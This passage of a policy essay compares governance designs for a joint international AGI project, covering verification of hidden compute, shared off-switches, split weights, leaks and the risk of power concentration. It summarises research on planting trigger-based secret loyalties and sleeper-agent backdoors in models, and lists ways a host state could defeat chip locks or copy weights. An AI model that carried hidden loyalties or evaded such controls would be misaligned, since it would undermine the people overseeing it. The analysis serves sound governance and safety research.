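In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, without a treaty organisation, and that people, funds and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any treaty written for AGI, and that influential shareholders would have a personal reason to defend it. The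 model could also start at once, since today's AI companies are already close to it, and it would need little or no public money.

Bostrom compares the fairness of this model with that of a national project using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. If they alone shared a national project equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, slightly above the 0.89 for all wealth. By this measure, open investment is a little more equal than a national project, and taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

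However, the ranking depends on how equality is measured. In the national project, any 1% of the world's people could own at most 24% of the total, because every American would have the same share. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its company stock. Anyone who worries mainly about a small elite would therefore judge the national project more equal.

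Bostrom does not apply the same method to Intelsat for AGI, but it comes out better than either of the others. The eight other founders have about 5% of the world's population. If each country divided its stake equally among its people, and people everywhere bought the 23% in proportion to population, the coefficient would be about 0.6. If a few rich investors bought the whole 23%, it would be about 0.85.

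Owning a share of the profits is also different from having a share of control. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and might reserve the strongest class for founders. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

Bostrom's main objections to a CERN for AGI are practical. The project would need a great deal of public money and long negotiations, and it might work more slowly than a company. Espionage would be hard to prevent because the staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection.

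Bostrom prefers the Intelsat model because its members earned a return on their investment. But a treaty would still take time, AI companies would rather run their own projects than do contract work, and a project owned only by governments would have no private owners to resist a seizure. Forethought's version partly answers this last objection by letting companies and individuals buy some of the 23%. Bostrom also concedes that a government-run project might seem more legitimate, and that foreign governments might prefer it because a company's taxes go mainly to its host country.

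The host country is also the weakest point in Bostrom's model. The host government could restrict sales of the AI to foreigners or break its promise not to seize the company. Bostrom accepts that China might keep its own AGI project for this reason, even if it owned many shares and trusted the United States to respect its ownership.

### Why a joint project needs a ban

Bostrom points out that founding a new project does not remove the existing ones. This problem affects all of these designs, including his own. CERN competed for decades with American accelerators, and Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from launching Intersputnik. A joint AGI project would attract some of the world's chips and researchers, but Bostrom doubts that any version feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. Without that lead, the project would add another team to the race, which usually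 makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

To end up with a single project, members have to shut down or absorb the projects on their own territory. This is the easier half, because they can use ordinary law. Forethought would have them ban large training runs outside the project. Belfield would prefer to have the newest chips sold first to the partnership, and perhaps in time only to it, rather than ban private training. Companies could buy older chips, but would have to join the partnership to work at the frontier. This might be easier to pass than a ban, but it wouldn't affect the large stocks of chips companies already own.

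The harder part is stopping states outside the project from building AGI themselves. A coalition of allies would have to use the same chip controls, trade penalties and threats as a single actor. It would start in a stronger position, since the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would be members. But an excluded China would face much the same prospect as under an American monopoly, and would have the same reasons for sabotage or war.

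Bringing China in would change this, but only if China also gave up its own projects. Bostrom doubts that either the United States or China would do so at present. He asks why, if both became willing, they would not accept a ban in favour of an American company in which both could own shares. He concedes that states might find it easier to give up their projects for an international body than for a foreign firm. This matters because the ban requires the greatest sacrifice of any part of a design, and the best argument for sharing control is that it might persuade a rival to accept one.

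### Starting after a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the ban first. Its US–China coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and restrict research on better algorithms. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The upper limit is the same as the one from 2023, but by 2025 some freely available models had already exceeded it. Training DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times as many operations.

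One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt is a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution. Others are years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

When such a project began, inspectors would already know where the chips were and no competitor would be close behind, so the project could be careful without first having to win a race. But states would have to accept the ban long before the project gave them anything in return.

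Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks whether creating a global project would be a good reason to relax a halt. Everyone outside the project would remain under the restrictions. Governments could easily check that the project existed, but its existence alone would not make AI safe, and it would still have to decide when to train something more capable. Finke also rates the idea low on precedent and on respect for sovereignty, since the project could become very powerful compared with any one member. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by refusing.

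Finke recommends a different way to end the halt. It would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave with four months' notice. States would probably sign this more readily than a plan for a joint project, but if negotiations failed, the race could restart with nothing to replace the halt. A joint project is harder to create, but it would let states resume development while keeping the ban on everyone else.

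A multi-sovereign compute organisation would leave more power with individual states. It would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure sites, where members would develop AI within agreed limits. The organisation could cut off access to its machines, and each state would also have its own ways to halt dangerous work, from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention without the others' consent. In effect, this applies the logic of mutual assured AI malfunction to partners in a project. The arrangement would protect members from one another and from the organisation itself, but one frightened or mistaken government could stop the work.

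### Which designs are really joint?

A project is joint only to the extent that more than one party can affect its main decisions. Several of the designs do not go very far in this direction:

| Design | Are the main rivals inside? | Who can decide alone? | Who can block a major decision? | What happens to outside projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Yes, if the US and China both join | Not settled | Not settled | Ban above 10²⁴ operations |
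| CERN for AI, one vote per state | Depends on membership | Nobody | Half the members | No ban unless members add one |
| Allied partnership | No | US | US; allies can only leave | Newest chips go to the partnership |
| Intelsat for AGI | China may buy shares | US, on ordinary decisions | US, or any four founders | Ban for members, trade penalties for others |
| Open global investment | As shareholders | Company, within the host's laws | Host government | No ban unless governments add one |
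| Project after a halt | Yes | Not settled | Not settled | Halt continues for outsiders |
| Compute organisation | Yes | Nobody | Any state willing to intervene | Members monitor and halt them |

Belfield's partnership would keep the United States in control, with partners who pay, advise and may leave. Bostrom's model, if it has one American company and a ban on competitors, is close to the single-actor route with foreign shareholders. Intelsat for AGI would let the United States control ordinary business but share control over a short list of major decisions, though only with allies. This would be a real improvement on an American monopoly for Britain or Japan, but would make little difference to China.

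The projects that would give the United States and China comparable power are also the least worked out. An obvious rule would be to give each a veto, but that could lead to a stalemate, which Forethought worries about in a project led by the United Nations. The harm from a stalemate would depend on what happens when the two sides disagree. If training continues until both vote to stop, either can keep a dangerous run going, whereas if every larger run needs both votes, a disagreement leads to a pause. The second rule would suit a project that put safety first, but it would also let a government that had fallen behind, or that was running its own secret project, hold up the joint one indefinitely.

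## How much trust does joint development need, and what can replace it?

Each partner in a joint AGI project has to trust the others on five points. Inspections, locks and law could replace some of this trust, but few of these tools were ready in 2026.

| What each partner must believe | What could stand in for trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs a secret parallel project | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence, whistleblowers | Usable against large sites, weak against small hidden ones |
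| The host will not seize the machines | Sites in several countries, a shared off-switch | Sites possible now, no prototype of the switch |
| Insiders will not leak the weights | Few people with access, split keys, limits on outgoing data | Usable in part |
| The AI is not secretly loyal to one partner | Joint review of training, independent audit teams | Early research |
| Nobody leaves with the knowledge and races ahead | Notice periods, surrender of chips on leaving | Draft treaty text only |

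*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection gets the top rating. Joint cryptographic control of training runs, in which several governments must approve a run before the chips will start it, gets the lowest. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

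### How reliable must the checks be?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't need to be close to perfect, because in a trust dilemma a state cheats only if it expects others to cheat. How reliable it must be depends on the payoffs. In the version of their game where a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of −10, a state should cooperate once it thinks the other is at least 58% likely to cooperate.

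Suppose a partner starts with a belief *q* that the other is honest. Inspections would find a secret project with probability *d* and never accuse an honest state. If the inspectors find nothing, the partner's belief rises to

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)).

A partner that starts at 50% trust reaches the threshold if inspections would catch 27% of secret projects. One that starts at 30% needs a detection rate of 69%, and one that starts at 10% needs 92%. Britain and the United States could therefore manage with fairly weak checks, while the United States and China would need strong ones. Repeated inspections help only if each visit has a new chance of finding something, and they can all miss a site that no inspector knows about.

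### Checking for secret projects

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement for a halt, but a joint project would need similar checks on any computers its members kept for themselves. The process has five parts.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above the agreement's limit of 16 H100s into a declared facility. It would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

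A register is only useful if someone can find the chips missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is about 10,000 H100s, because they have more cooling equipment than is normal for buildings of their size. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These limits assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public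 analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that training an AGI takes 10²⁷ operations today and that this number falls by two-thirds each year. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish the job in about 290 days. A cluster of 10,000 would need eight years if it started today, but less than one if it started in two years. A member of a joint project would also know the project's best methods and could use them in a secret project of its own.

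**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the register, and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the site between visits. Ansari's main reservation is the amount of labour this takes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists remote video inspections and walkthroughs directed by an auditor, which are already fairly established. It also lists a newer method that times how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, but the method can't find unregistered chips.

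If members suspected that a country had an undeclared site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. Meanwhile, other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. 10,000 H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, so they would be hard to remove in a day, though the operators could quickly erase their work.

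Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, which is a serious gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

For large training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the operator would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to check that the run used only methods on an approved list, then approve it in writing.

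Inspectors could check that the operator ran what it declared by repeating part of the work. The operator would save the weights at intervals, and inspectors would retrain the model from one saved version to the next and compare the results. This works best against large deceptions. Suppose the saved versions divide a run into 1,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 20 at random. They have an 88% chance of repeating at least one that the operator lied about if it lied about 100, but only a 2% chance if it lied about one. Ansari thinks these methods still need research. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work.

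Members of the agreement would keep spying on each other, and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide banned work from them. Its technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each reach their own conclusions.

Research is harder to spot than large-scale training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers are easier to track, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could interview them and monitor where they work. This will help less once AI does most of the research, because AI systems are easy to copy and hard to count.

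The draft protects whistleblowers by forbidding retaliation, canceling secrecy contracts that would silence them, and offering asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If each of 1,000 people on a secret project had an independent 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk that year would be about 63%, compared with about 10% for a project of 100 people.

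### Openness and secrecy

A state that allows inspections must show enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that its rivals learn how to defeat it. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem is the main reason arms control is rare. Agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology isn't deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy.

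Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because its data centres would be huge and recognisable, and nothing would depend on the project yet. They advise states to keep these data centres separate from those that run military AI. Their argument is weaker where one data centre both trains new models and serves existing customers.

In a joint project, the partners already share the main data centres and methods, so inspections there reveal fewer secrets. Inspection conflicts more with secrecy at the computers each partner keeps for its military and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Governments would find this easier to accept, but they could also use those sites to hide a project.

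One way to reduce the conflict is a check that reveals only whether someone has broken the rules. Scher describes AI systems that would run such a check by reading an organisation's code. Inspectors would still have to know that the system had read the right code and that nobody had tricked it.

The partners would also have to agree on who makes the checking equipment, because China would suspect an American device of spying, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of a cluster's activity without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from this evidence whether the operator had complied. Ansari argues that checking equipment need not be unbreakable, as long as breaking it always leaves a trace.

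### A shared off-switch

The kill switches in Forethought's plan are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres on its soil.

Suppose each of the nine founders sends a digitally signed permission every hour, and the chips run only while at least four valid permissions arrive. Any six partners can stop the project by withholding theirs, because only three remain. Five cannot, because four remain. The host can't get round this by cutting the cables, since its own machines would then stop too. But a host that controls the site has other options:

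- **Find three friends.** The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia could keep the machines running even if the other five founders objected.
- **Forge permissions.** The host would have to steal the secret keys of three partners. It could also reuse old permissions, unless each one expired quickly and answered a new random number from the chip.
- **Remove the lock.** If the lock is ordinary software, the host's engineers can replace it, so it has to be part of the chip.
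- **Move the model.** The host could copy the weights to chips that have no lock. The switch therefore works only if every large cluster in the host country has a lock or an inspector.

Ansari describes two designs for a lock inside the chip. One spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, each of which disables part of it when permission runs out. Ten thousand of them, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The other design puts a guard processor in a sealed case and burns out tiny fuses if anyone opens it. Both still need research. Partners would also have to make sure the chip's designer had not left a secret way around the lock, a particular worry when the main designer is a company in the host country.

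The number of permissions required determines who has power over the machines. The last column below assumes that each permission fails to arrive 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Permissions needed | Partners needed to stop it | Partners needed to keep it running | Chance of an accidental stop in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 in 830,000 |
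| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 in 12 |

Requiring nine permissions would let any one founder blackmail the rest, and would stop the machines by accident about twice a day. Requiring six seems more sensible than requiring four. With six, any four founders could stop the machines, the same number that can block a major decision under Forethought's voting rule, and accidental stops would be very rare.

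A determined host could probably defeat any lock given enough time alone with the chips. But if that took months, the partners would have that long to respond, whereas a host with unlocked machines could take over in an afternoon.

### Splitting the weights

Forethought would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, and six of the nine (two-thirds) would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted. The standard way to split a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and find the key, but five reveal nothing about the key because they are consistent with every possible one.

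The weakness is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so a host could wait until six partners had unlocked the model for ordinary use and then copy the weights from the machines' memory. Some chips can keep data protected while they work on it, but Ansari reports that current versions can't do this for a job spread over many chips.

Partners could instead keep different layers of the model in different countries, so that no site held the whole model. This would make the model slow. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, so a model split between the two could write at most about 14 words or word fragments a second in any one answer. Training would slow down even more, because the chips have to exchange far more data.

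### Could the AI be secretly loyal to one partner?

A partner could make the AI work for it without seizing the machines. Its engineers might slip examples into the training data that teach the AI to favour their government whenever a certain phrase appears. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the rules for the AI's values should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, but they can't guarantee that training will produce an AI with those values.

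Hidden behaviour in a model can be hard to remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Planting such behaviour may also take little data. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models of very different sizes.

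Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. So partners should insist on full access, and each should have its own audit team. Remote access to the finished model, which some partnership plans offer their members, would not be enough. Even full access may fail against a government that has worked hard to hide its changes. Partners can repeat parts of the training to show that the project used the data it declared, but they still have to find a few hundred bad documents among billions.

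### Would a multinational staff leak more?

Bostrom and others worry that a multinational project would be full of spies, and the Manhattan Project offers some support for this. The least careful partner in a joint project can undermine everyone's security. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet Klaus Fuchs, a spy who came to Los Alamos with the British mission.

But national projects leak too. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos, were American. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did there, and rival teams would stay close behind.

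The number of people with access may also matter more than their nationalities. The whistleblower calculation applies here too, except that the goal is now for nobody to talk. If a multinational staff doubled each person's yearly chance of leaking to 0.2%, but only 100 people had access, the chance of a leak that year would be 18%, compared with 63% for a national project with 1,000 people at 0.1% each. A multinational project can also require two people from different countries to approve every copy of the weights, which makes it harder for one government's agents to act alone.

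Limits on outgoing data would make a model harder to steal, no matter who worked on the project. If a data centre could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 300 days to extract a 3-terabyte model. The limit would suit a research project better than a public service, since a million users who each received 10,000 characters a day would use up the whole allowance. It also wouldn't stop an engineer from sharing a good idea outside the project.

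### Can a partner leave and race ahead?

No treaty can make engineers forget what they have learned, so Scher and colleagues concentrate on chips. Under their draft treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, it would hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment under the supervision of the other countries.

A country with few chips of its own would have little choice, but the United States or China could keep its chips and dare the others to react. The draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, so against a great power this safeguard depends on the same threats as the single-actor route. A joint project could lower the danger by placing more of its chips in smaller member countries, where a great power could not take them without attacking a partner.

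### Britain and the Quebec Agreement

Atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States shows how success can change a partnership. In 1941 British scientists were the first to make a detailed case that a bomb was feasible, and they shared it with the Americans. As the American project grew, the United States needed Britain less, and by early 1943 it had restricted what it told the British. Churchill and Roosevelt repaired the partnership in August with the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to use it against others or give others information about it only if both agreed. British scientists then joined the work at Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war.

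The wartime partnership with Britain did not last long. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which cut Britain off by making almost all information about atomic weapons secret by default. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, because the leaders had kept it secret. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. By then it had decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

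The two countries were close allies and had just won a war together, yet the stronger partner did not keep its promise once it no longer needed help. Britain's veto was a clause in a secret document, and Britain had no physical means of enforcing it. Britain regained its place by building the weapon itself, which a joint AGI project is supposed to make unnecessary. An American president might make similar promises to partners in an AGI project, and a later president or Congress might not keep them.

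### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted the plan.

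According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Even without these problems, the Soviet Union would have found the order of steps hard to accept. It would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had the only bombs. If Washington had then changed its mind, Moscow would have lost its best chance to catch up.

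A leader that offers to share AGI after building it would face the same suspicion. A joint project that starts earlier avoids this problem because nobody yet has an AGI to give up. But it could still end as the Anglo-American partnership did, when one member no longer needs the others. To prevent that, the partners would need physical control over the machines before the project succeeds.

Tamper-resistant controls inside chips may not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to get into wide use. If work had begun in April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that once the controls were developed, engineers could add them to existing chips within one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, partners would have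 to rely mainly on placing machines in several countries and stationing inspectors at each site, neither of which needs new technology.

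## Would control of the only AGI be abused, and would the arrangement last?

Locks and inspectors can protect the partners in a joint project from one another, but everyone outside the project is still affected by what its controllers do with the only AGI. If a single actor has the monopoly, there may be no partners to object.

### How an AI project could become a government

In the Forethought note *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

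Their argument starts from a choice every developer must make. If alignment works, somebody must decide which values the AGI follows and whose orders it obeys, usually by writing a constitution. Any constitution has gaps, and somebody must fill them and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control how the AGI behaves, along with any successors it helps to build.

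As long as AI is one product among many, the project's power is ordinary business power. It becomes political power if a large intelligence explosion gives the project a decisive strategic advantage before anyone can stop it. The project might then hand power back by publishing the weights or giving them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

Whether this happens depends on how fast the explosion is, how far it goes and how much of it takes place inside one project. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. But if monthly doubling stops after three doublings, the leader's systems are never more than eight times as capable, and the rival catches up six months after the leader reaches that limit. The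 leader also needs nobody's permission if it can improve its software on its own chips, but if it has to order new chips from Taiwan, it depends on a supplier that can bargain with it.

MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but do not know whether it would be fast, long and concentrated enough for one project's board to end up ruling the world. Anyone who expects bottlenecks, or who doubts that AI can defeat nuclear deterrents, should consider this unlikely. But even a small chance of it is a good reason to care who sits on the board.

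### A company, a state or a coalition?

A company is the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own government would probably take it over first. If a company did get that far, the result would probably be bad. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would make that person an autocrat. If it obeyed the company's formal rules, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or simply ignore it. At best, power would belong to the largest shareholders. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that nobody has designed or tested company law for governing political power. They also expect a government takeover to be hasty and to leave out allies.

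Some people prefer a government project because democracy has the best record of any system for controlling political power, and because governments have more legitimacy than companies. But they concede that governments face fewer checks than companies do, so pushing for a government project could concentrate power even further. Foreign countries might restrain the project by threatening war, or by withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the AGI's weights.

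If one member of a coalition turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. But a coalition is harder for outsiders to check than any one member would be. It has more military power, may control the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer strong countries to oppose it, so almost nobody could stop its members if they agreed to abuse their position.

A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note objects that elected leaders in democracies have never before been able to seize so much power so quickly. The reader proposes training AI on many small computers with different owners. That looks impractical for the largest models, which need fast links between chips, but the objection about democracies still holds.

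### Why AI would make a coup easier

Even the most powerful rulers have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work instead. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one person. A developer might build secret loyalties into AI that the army later adopts. Or a small group might keep for itself the capabilities most useful in a coup, such as strategic planning, hacking and weapons design.

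Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to obey, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If AI replaces most of them and the plotters need only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%. Real people watch each other and often join the side that seems to be winning, and a coup can survive a few refusals, so 0.004% is much too low an estimate of the coup's chance of success. But when a plot needs fewer people, fewer have a chance to stop it by refusing.

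Good intentions at the start are weak protection against later abuse. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them, stop working with them or vote them out. A group that controlled the only AGI would need very little from anyone else, and its top jobs would attract people who want power. Even if the group stayed kind, everyone else would live as they pleased only for as long as it allowed. The philosopher Philip Pettit counts this as a loss of freedom, even if the ruler never interferes.

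### The verdict against a single Western project

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, tentatively oppose centralising Western AGI development in a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but cannot tell whether it would increase or reduce racing with China.

A merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models quickly and cheaply, which gives the rest of the world access to powerful AI, but a monopolist could keep its best systems to itself. The project would also become more closely tied to the US government, because one president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its designers could build in some competition, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a monopolist could drop those rules once they became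 inconvenient because, unlike competing companies, it wouldn't need to open up its models to survive.

It is unclear whether centralising development would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralising would do more to protect the model weights against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

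Hadshar and Davidson disagree that a single project is inevitable, a claim some people use to argue that governments should start designing a good one now. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and the government can be heavily involved through contracts.

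They also think regulators could keep a leading company from gaining a decisive advantage. Regulators might require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model (effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips). Rivals would be about a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, but only about a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. In an intelligence explosion, this rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage better than a rule requiring it to release models after a fixed delay. However, more companies would hold weights nearly as good as the best, which would give thieves more targets.

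Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could be wrong, for instance if only a centralised project could keep its weights secure, or if someone designed checks that a single project could not evade. They have not yet seen any checks that look strong enough.

The verdict concerns one Western project versus several, so it is compatible with the view that a coalition is safer than a single state. The two comparisons can still support different policies. In the plan for an Intelsat for AGI, Forethought tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but one of its main reservations is that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less.

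### Does a coalition check its members?

In a simple model from MacAskill and Hadshar, a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* countries would have to act together to do this, the chance that all their leaders want to is 0.2 to the power of *n*, or 0.16% for four countries.

The formula fits a coalition in which four particular countries must agree. The risk is higher if several different groups of members could take over. Suppose the nine founders of Forethought's project could take over whenever the United States and at least five others agreed. The chance of a takeover is then 0.2, the chance that the US leader is willing, times the chance that at least five of the other eight leaders are willing. This comes to about 0.2%, whereas the formula with *n* = 6 gives only 0.006%.

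The model's other assumptions matter much more:

| Assumption | Chance of autocracy |
|---|---|
| The United States alone decides | 20% |
| The United States and any five others must agree | 0.2% |
| As above, but each leader is 50% likely to be willing | 18% |
| As above at 20%, but with a 5% chance that all turn authoritarian together | 5% |
| As above at 20%, but the United States can seize the machines half the time | 10% |

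The 50% case is possible because the 20% figure describes ordinary politics, and control of AGI would be a much stronger temptation. Leaders of several member states may also fail at the same time. Another reader of the note observes that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. If national elections decided who controlled AGI, politics in all the member states might merge into a single contest that one movement could win everywhere.

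Votes alone would not bring the risk below 1%. The locks on the machines would also have to stop a determined American government about 96% of the time, as the last row shows.

### How many people does it represent?

MacAskill and Hadshar do not want every country to govern the project. They think the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power and might go ahead alone if others insisted. They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes before every country is included. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. They value this diversity because it makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and because people with different values can compromise.

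This way of counting also weakens the case for the coalition. The United States has about 340 million people, the nine founders have about 760 million and the world has about 8.2 billion. Expanding from the United States to all nine founders adds only 0.35 orders of magnitude, while expanding from the founders to the world adds 1.03. If expanding to the world is too small a step to matter much, expanding to the founders matters even less. The case for a coalition over a single democracy therefore has to rest on checking power.

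Population is also a crude measure of diversity. None of the nine founding countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so their 760 million people may hold a narrower range of moral views than a much smaller sample drawn from the whole world.

Their most controversial argument is that global democracy might itself lead to authoritarianism. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

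The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?*, which covers the same 24 countries. Pew's headline figure is a median of 31%, with countries ranging from 8% (Sweden) to 85% (India). The 64% is probably a population-weighted average. If so, India strongly affects it, because about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries live there. Without India, the average would be about 49%.

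The answers are also a poor guide to how governments would behave. When Pew Research Center asked what would improve democracy, no more than 1% of respondents in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system. The survey did not cover China or Russia, whose role in the project is the hardest question. Even for the likely members, 31% is not very reassuring, and the figure is 38% among Americans under 30.

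The obvious objection to the coalition is that only about 9% of humanity would have a vote on everyone's future. Forethought admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to letting one country decide everything. MacAskill and Hadshar would give authoritarian governments very little formal power, so China and Russia would have to rely on the coalition's promises.

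### Safeguards inside one project

A government that builds AGI alone could still set up checks on itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes seven sets of safeguards for an American project, drawing on interviews with experts.

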